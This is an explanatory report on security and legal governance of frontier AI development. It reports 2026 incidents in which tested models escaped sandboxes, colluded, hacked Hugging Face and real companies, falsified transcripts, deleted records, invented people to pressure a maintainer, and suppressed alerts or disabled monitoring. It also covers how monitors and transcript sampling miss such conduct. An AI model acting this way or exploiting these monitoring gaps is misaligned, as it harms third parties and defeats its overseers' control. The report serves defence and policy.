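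Signatories must also run quick evaluations throughout development. The European Commission's text suggests running them when a model gets new users or new "affordances", meaning tools and connections. Giving an unreleased model internet access is a clear reason to run one.

### What the states ask about internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York and Illinois take the same general approach.

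The duty covers only catastrophic risk as the state laws define it, and none of the known 2026 testing incidents came close to that level of harm. A developer could honestly conclude that a badly isolated hacking test posed no catastrophic risk and leave it out. The duty also might not apply to a capable research model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Requiring a second person

Banks have long divided sensitive jobs so that no employee can complete one alone. At an AI developer, separation of duties would mean that the engineer who runs a test can't also switch off its monitoring. Two-person approval would mean that nobody can copy a model's weights until a colleague agrees.

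Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.2% chance of being willing to steal the weights:

| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 6.1% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 0.07% |

Cutting the number of people with access helps more than adding an approver, and doing both helps most. Adding an approver also means that a thief has to find a willing accomplice without approaching someone who would report them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

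As with the claims assistant's emails, approval fails if the second person clicks without reading. It also fails if a thief has stolen both accounts, so the approver should confirm each copy from a separate device. An AI agent's approval shouldn't count, since whatever fooled one copy of a model may fool another. Restarting a stopped model should also require two people, though one person should be able to stop it alone.

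Administrators can often edit the logs on machines they run, so a dishonest one could erase evidence of misuse. The developer should send each entry immediately to storage that a different team controls and that accepts additions but not changes. It can also include in each entry a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the other team needs to keep its own copy of the latest one.

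### The alleged insider at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in one of its conference rooms. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October and charged with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer was not authorized to enter the room but was near it about six times that month, and used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. Prosecutors did not explain in the complaint what the recordings were for.

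OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty, so the account remains an allegation.

If it is true, encrypting the weights would have made no difference, because the target was what people said in a meeting. The room had no camera when the device was installed. Developers that guard their servers closely should also restrict and log entry to rooms where staff discuss unreleased models, and search those rooms regularly.

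### How tests reached real organisations

Testers usually measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They reduce or switch off the safeguards that apply to customers, so the safety of the test depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. In 2026 these protections failed in different ways at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

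| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Meant to be off, but models got out | Meant to be off, but a misconfiguration left it on | On by design |
| Monitoring | Existing monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the test | Mostly reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring, not built for the test |
| Faulty tasks | Many were impossible | Some intended targets were unreachable | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
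| How staff found out | Security alert | Search of old transcripts | Security alert |

OpenAI's incident was the largest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover its planned fixes.

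The incident caused limited harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

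OpenAI made two notable mistakes in setting up the test. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. It also left the test outside its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

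OpenAI could have stopped testing when one team noticed the escape in late May, and it had later chances too. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, made repairs and let testing resume. The leaders handling that response didn't know how significant their colleagues' earlier observations were.

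At Anthropic, the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that neither company knew the machines were online. In the most damaging case, a model extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) adds that this model deleted records. Anthropic also discloses a fourth incident, from January, which it discovered only in August.

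Reviewing a sample of transcripts would probably not have caught these cases. In its first search, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6), and staff would have needed to review about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. But by September it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed good evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

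UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts at one challenge by Mythos 5 and six other models. In 10 of the attempts, the model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

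Asking a model whether an action is harmful is a poor safeguard. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

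### Running a test safely

**Testers should verify isolation before each test**, because someone may have reconfigured the machine since the last check. An automatic script can try to contact an outside server that the tester owns, and cancel the test if it succeeds. Anthropic now also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Testers should confirm that each task has a permitted solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because falsely telling a model that there is no internet can lead it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

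Some tests are less realistic without internet access and might underestimate what an attacker could do. AISI originally allowed internet access so that models could download tools. Testers can often copy those tools into the sandbox instead, and AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

**Test systems should hold no live credentials.** The model being tested needs a connection to the servers that run it, but the key for that connection can stay outside the sandbox, in a small relay program that adds it to each request. Test accounts should give access to nothing outside the test. These measures can't protect passwords that other organisations have left exposed online, so test systems still need isolation.

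**Developers should watch outbound traffic while a test runs.** AISI's security team stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual data leaving a test system, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Network records help because they don't depend on what the model reports about its own actions. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Test logs therefore need the same protection as administrators' logs.

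**The developer should name someone who can stop the run.** That person's deadline shouldn't depend on the results, and they need a deputy for nights and weekends. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will interrupt some harmless tests, but a dangerous one will no longer continue just because staff are unsure about the alarm. Whoever approves a restart should first see every earlier warning about the same system. Seeing those warnings might have changed OpenAI's decision in July.

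**Developers should warn affected third parties.** The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and sent its warnings on 27 July. A thief with the same credentials could have exploited that delay. A developer can save time by preparing a message and a list of security contacts at major platforms in advance. It should tell the affected organisations what the model accessed, which credentials to replace and what the model left behind.

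The health insurer needs a smaller version of these precautions. A test copy of its claims assistant should use invented member records and an email tool that delivers only to an internal mailbox. Otherwise, a test that hides instructions in a letter could send a real member's file to a stranger. The insurer can also ask the AI company whether its outside testers must follow the same isolation rules as its own staff.

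### Old rules or new ones?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation sees mostly familiar failures. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that longstanding practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or reduced the Hugging Face incident. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly.

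The Anthropic cases fit this view well, since the company believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues instead that progress has outpaced several existing practices, that risks now arise during development, and that developers urgently need new controls. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

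OpenAI's case gives this view some support. The company had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Conventional security deals with unknown flaws by adding further barriers and assuming that one will fail. It is less useful against a test subject that gives misleading reasons for its actions, falsifies its own records or recruits other agents, and it doesn't cover how to train a model to stop when a task is impossible.

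The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because EFF is mainly discussing what the law should require and AISI what developers still need to invent. Lawmakers could already require verified isolation, live monitoring and a named person with authority to stop a test. Rules on detecting misleading reasoning would be premature while the monitors can be fooled. AISI says it wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

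## Reporting incidents and proving compliance

A company that suspects a breach often has to notify the authorities before it knows exactly what happened. Months later, it may have to prove to a regulator or a court that its security was adequate. Both tasks depend on what staff do in the first hours.

### From suspicion to correction

1. Contain the breach. The insurer could switch off its claims assistant's email tool and cancel the assistant's credentials. A developer could cut the affected machines' outbound connections. Staff should copy a machine's memory before restarting it, because a restart can erase evidence.
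2. Preserve the logs. Staff should stop automatic deletion and ask suppliers to do the same. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* relays the European Commission's warning that the relevant information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost".
3. Identify the data and models affected. The company needs to know whose records leaked, which countries those people live in and which version of the model was running.
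4. Decide which legal definitions the incident meets. The company should record its reasons, including its reasons for not reporting. The GDPR requires controllers to document every personal data breach, even one they need not report.
5. Notify. The first report can be incomplete. The GDPR lets a company supply information in phases, and the three state AI laws allow amended reports.
6. Correct the cause, test the fix and update the earlier reports.

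Someone should also write down when staff first noticed a problem and when they became reasonably sure of it, because the time limit for reporting starts at different moments under different laws.

### Deadlines and what triggers them

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define this as one of four events:

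- someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

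The table adds the European rules and the two sector laws that matter most to the insurer.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that one has occurred, or having enough facts to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
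| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer to the state emergency agency and attorney general | Having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| All three states | Frontier developer to the police or another suitable authority | Discovering that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatory to the AI Office | Learning that its model was involved in: serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; a death; or serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively |
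| GDPR | Controller to the data protection regulator | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible |
| GDPR | Controller to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident affecting a product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
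| DORA | Financial company to its supervisor | Classifying a technology incident as major | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| HIPAA | Insurer or hospital to the people affected, and to the US health department | Discovering a breach of unsecured health records | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days |

The event that triggers a reporting deadline can matter as much as the deadline's length. A California developer that suspects an incident but hasn't confirmed it could argue that the 15 days haven't started, which gives it a reason to investigate slowly. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor proposed California's terms, but legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger.

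The reports also differ. The states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU Code requires much more, including the chain of events, an analysis of the causes and the developer's response. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form for these reports that the Commission published in November 2025.

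In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so compliance staff should check whether the proposal has become law.

### Leaked records and stolen weights

Suppose that at 9:00 on a Monday the insurer confirms a leak. Hidden instructions in several letters had made its assistant email 2,000 members' files to an outside address. Of those members, 1,200 live in the EU and 800 in the United States.

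At the same hour, a developer that has signed the EU Code confirms that an intruder has copied all the weights of its newest frontier model. Nobody appears to have been hurt.

| Rule | Insurer's leaked records | Developer's stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| The three state AI laws | No report, because the insurer is not a frontier developer | No report unless death or bodily injury results |
| EU Code | Possibly a report by the AI company within 15 days | A report within 5 days |
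| GDPR | Regulator by 9:00 on Thursday; EU members without undue delay | 72 hours, if the weights contain personal data and the theft may put people at risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the attacker exploited a flaw in a product the insurer supplies, such as its app | Probably none for a hosted model |
| DORA | By 9:00 on Tuesday at the latest, if the incident is major | None |
| HIPAA | The 800 American members and the health department within 60 days | None, unless the intruder also took health records |

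The insurer's first deadline therefore probably comes from financial law. The insurer should also check state insurance laws, many of which give insurers about three days to notify the state's regulator. The AI company's duty to report is less certain. The leak may have infringed EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and the Code counts such an infringement as a serious incident. However, the AI company could argue that the insurer's settings caused the leak.

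If the AI company had discovered the leak first, the GDPR would have required it to tell the insurer "without undue delay", but the law sets no specific deadline for this. The insurer should set one in the contract, such as 24 hours. Otherwise a slow supplier could leave members exposed for days before the insurer can warn them.

The developer has to report the theft to the AI Office within five days because it signed the Code. The duty would be less certain for a developer that hadn't signed. Article 55 would still require it to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and damage to property and does not mention stolen weights.

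### Why a stolen model may go unreported

Under the state laws, the developer would not have to report the theft until it injured somebody. The 24-hour rule also applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft that has injured nobody does not meet that definition. Neither deadline would apply even if the developer learned that the thief was about to use the model to attack a hospital.

The developer may also never learn that an injury resulted, because investigators of a later attack may have no way to tell which model the attacker used.

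New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule in June 2025, which didn't require an injury. It covered theft or escape of weights if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York dropped this wording when it aligned its law with California's.

A defender of the narrower definition could argue that it keeps officials from receiving a report every time an employee opens a file without permission, since the first category covers any unauthorised access. They could also argue that it avoids creating a state record of weaknesses the developer hasn't yet fixed, and that it fits the purpose of the laws, which concern catastrophic harm and leave ordinary theft to the police.

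The first point is a good reason to exclude minor access, but not the loss of a whole model. Lawmakers could require a report within 72 hours when a developer reasonably believes that an outsider has copied most of a frontier model's weights. Such reports should be rare. The second point is weaker because all three states already keep incident reports out of public records. On the third point, California's legislators found in the same bill that timely reports keep officials "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and a report that arrives after someone has died does little to achieve that.

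California's bill also contains a wider definition that counts property damage or loss as well as injury, but it appears only in the chapter on whistleblowers, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. New York may be able to narrow the gap without a new statute, because its AI office can consider additional reporting requirements through regulation.

The public will learn little about the incidents that developers report. CalMatters (2025) notes that people cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that copies sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Thefts may therefore still have occurred even if none are made public.

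### What counts as proof

A company needs evidence from the system itself to prove that it followed its written policy, because the policy shows only what the company intended to do. Each kind of evidence has a different weakness.

A test result shows that a control worked on a particular version of the system on a particular day. If the AI company has since replaced the model, the result shows little about the current system. Logs show what happened, provided nobody could alter them and they record the right events. Results from a red team, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, show how far skilled attackers got. A report of no successful attacks is meaningful only if it also states how much time the team had, which systems it could reach and which methods it tried.

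Outside review makes all of this more credible because the reviewer has less reason to overlook problems. Its value depends on access, though, because a reviewer who sees only documents the company selected can confirm that the documents are consistent but not that they are complete.

An auditor can test the insurer's evidence by choosing a past date and asking what the assistant could do that day. The insurer should be able to produce records of the model version in use, who could open members' files, the last test before that date and any failures still unresolved. If staff had to reconstruct this from memory, the insurer would also struggle to defend itself after a breach.

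Signatories to the EU Code must keep incident records for at least five years. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, staff should first copy the relevant entries into the incident file so they remain available as evidence for these records.

Appendix 4.5 of the Code covers security assurance, meaning evidence that the defences meet the developer's stated goal. The European Commission's text includes:

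- independent security reviews by outsiders;
- attack exercises against networks and buildings;
- rewards for members of the public who find flaws;
- tests of whether protections against insiders work;
- a secure way for outsiders to report problems;
- software that detects intrusions, and a team that responds to its alerts.

Most of these are active checks, so paperwork alone can't satisfy the appendix. But a developer can commission a narrow review, and the Code doesn't require it to publish the results.

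### Illinois's annual audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

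The developer can still make the auditors' work difficult by forbidding them to copy documents, restricting their notes and requiring them to read everything on its premises. Some limits are reasonable, since an auditor's laptop full of security plans would attract attackers. But an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes.

The scope of the audit is a more serious weakness. The law requires an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor can examine that process. But the law doesn't clearly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The auditor also measures the developer against its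 own framework, so a company that promised little could have poor security and still get a clean report.

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have voluntarily given outsiders deeper access. Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

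OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits the access, because someone who works among the staff can notice problems that no prepared document mentions. It fits the authority less well, because a bank examiner works for the government and can demand records by law, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to it.

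Redacting a password from a published assessment is harmless, but redacting the number of failed tests could change a reader's conclusion. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed and whether the omissions affect their findings. Delaying publication is easiest to justify while the developer fixes a flaw that attackers could exploit, and the delay should have an end date.

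Embedded assessors are likely to learn more than statutory auditors about how a developer works, but they depend on the developer's consent. The Illinois auditors will have a right to the evidence they need, but only to answer a narrower question. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring embedded assessors at the largest developers and letting them report serious problems directly to the state.

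### Fines compared with revenue

The table shows maximum penalties for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about that figure.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
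| New York and Illinois AI laws | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
| GDPR duties on security and breach notification | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | $1 billion |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main security and reporting duties | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.25 billion |
| AI Act duties for systemic-risk models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |

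A company of that size takes in $1 million about every 10 minutes and $3 million about every half hour. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fines are a larger share of annual revenue, but still only 0.2% and 0.6%.

A fine this small can cost less than compliance. If an Illinois audit cost $2 million, a developer that skipped the first one would save money even after paying the maximum penalty. The penalty for skipping a second could reach $3 million, which is more than the audit would cost. New York's final law lowered its maximum penalties from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature had originally approved, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

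All three states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

Only the states' attorneys general can seek these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. Victims can still sue under other laws. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a proposed class action over a leak of users' names, email addresses and locations. The plaintiff relies on California law, the companies' general duty of care and an implied contract to keep the data private. The insurer's members could bring similar claims, and those in the EU can also seek compensation under the GDPR.

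### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit is in San Francisco Superior Court and names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

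Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

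OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident, and to its stronger safeguards.

Similar failures at other developers may help OpenAI argue that its practices were normal for the industry. They are a weaker answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 could be important evidence, but only if both figures count the same kind of event and OpenAI implied that its public list was complete. Against the nuisance claim, OpenAI could argue that the attack is over and that it has fixed the causes, while the state would have to show a continuing danger.

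The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of related profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500). But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The court orders and loss of profits could matter more to OpenAI than penalties of either size.

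The reported claims rest on general laws rather than SB 53. A likely reason is that the July attack didn't kill or injure anyone, so it would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the models' deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. The state can act under general laws without proving that, but a judge then has to decide after the event what monitoring would have been adequate.

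The case is at an early stage, and there appeared to be no ruling by early December. On 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported Bonta's comments on the case. Other states may also act. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that has demanded answers from the company about the same attack.
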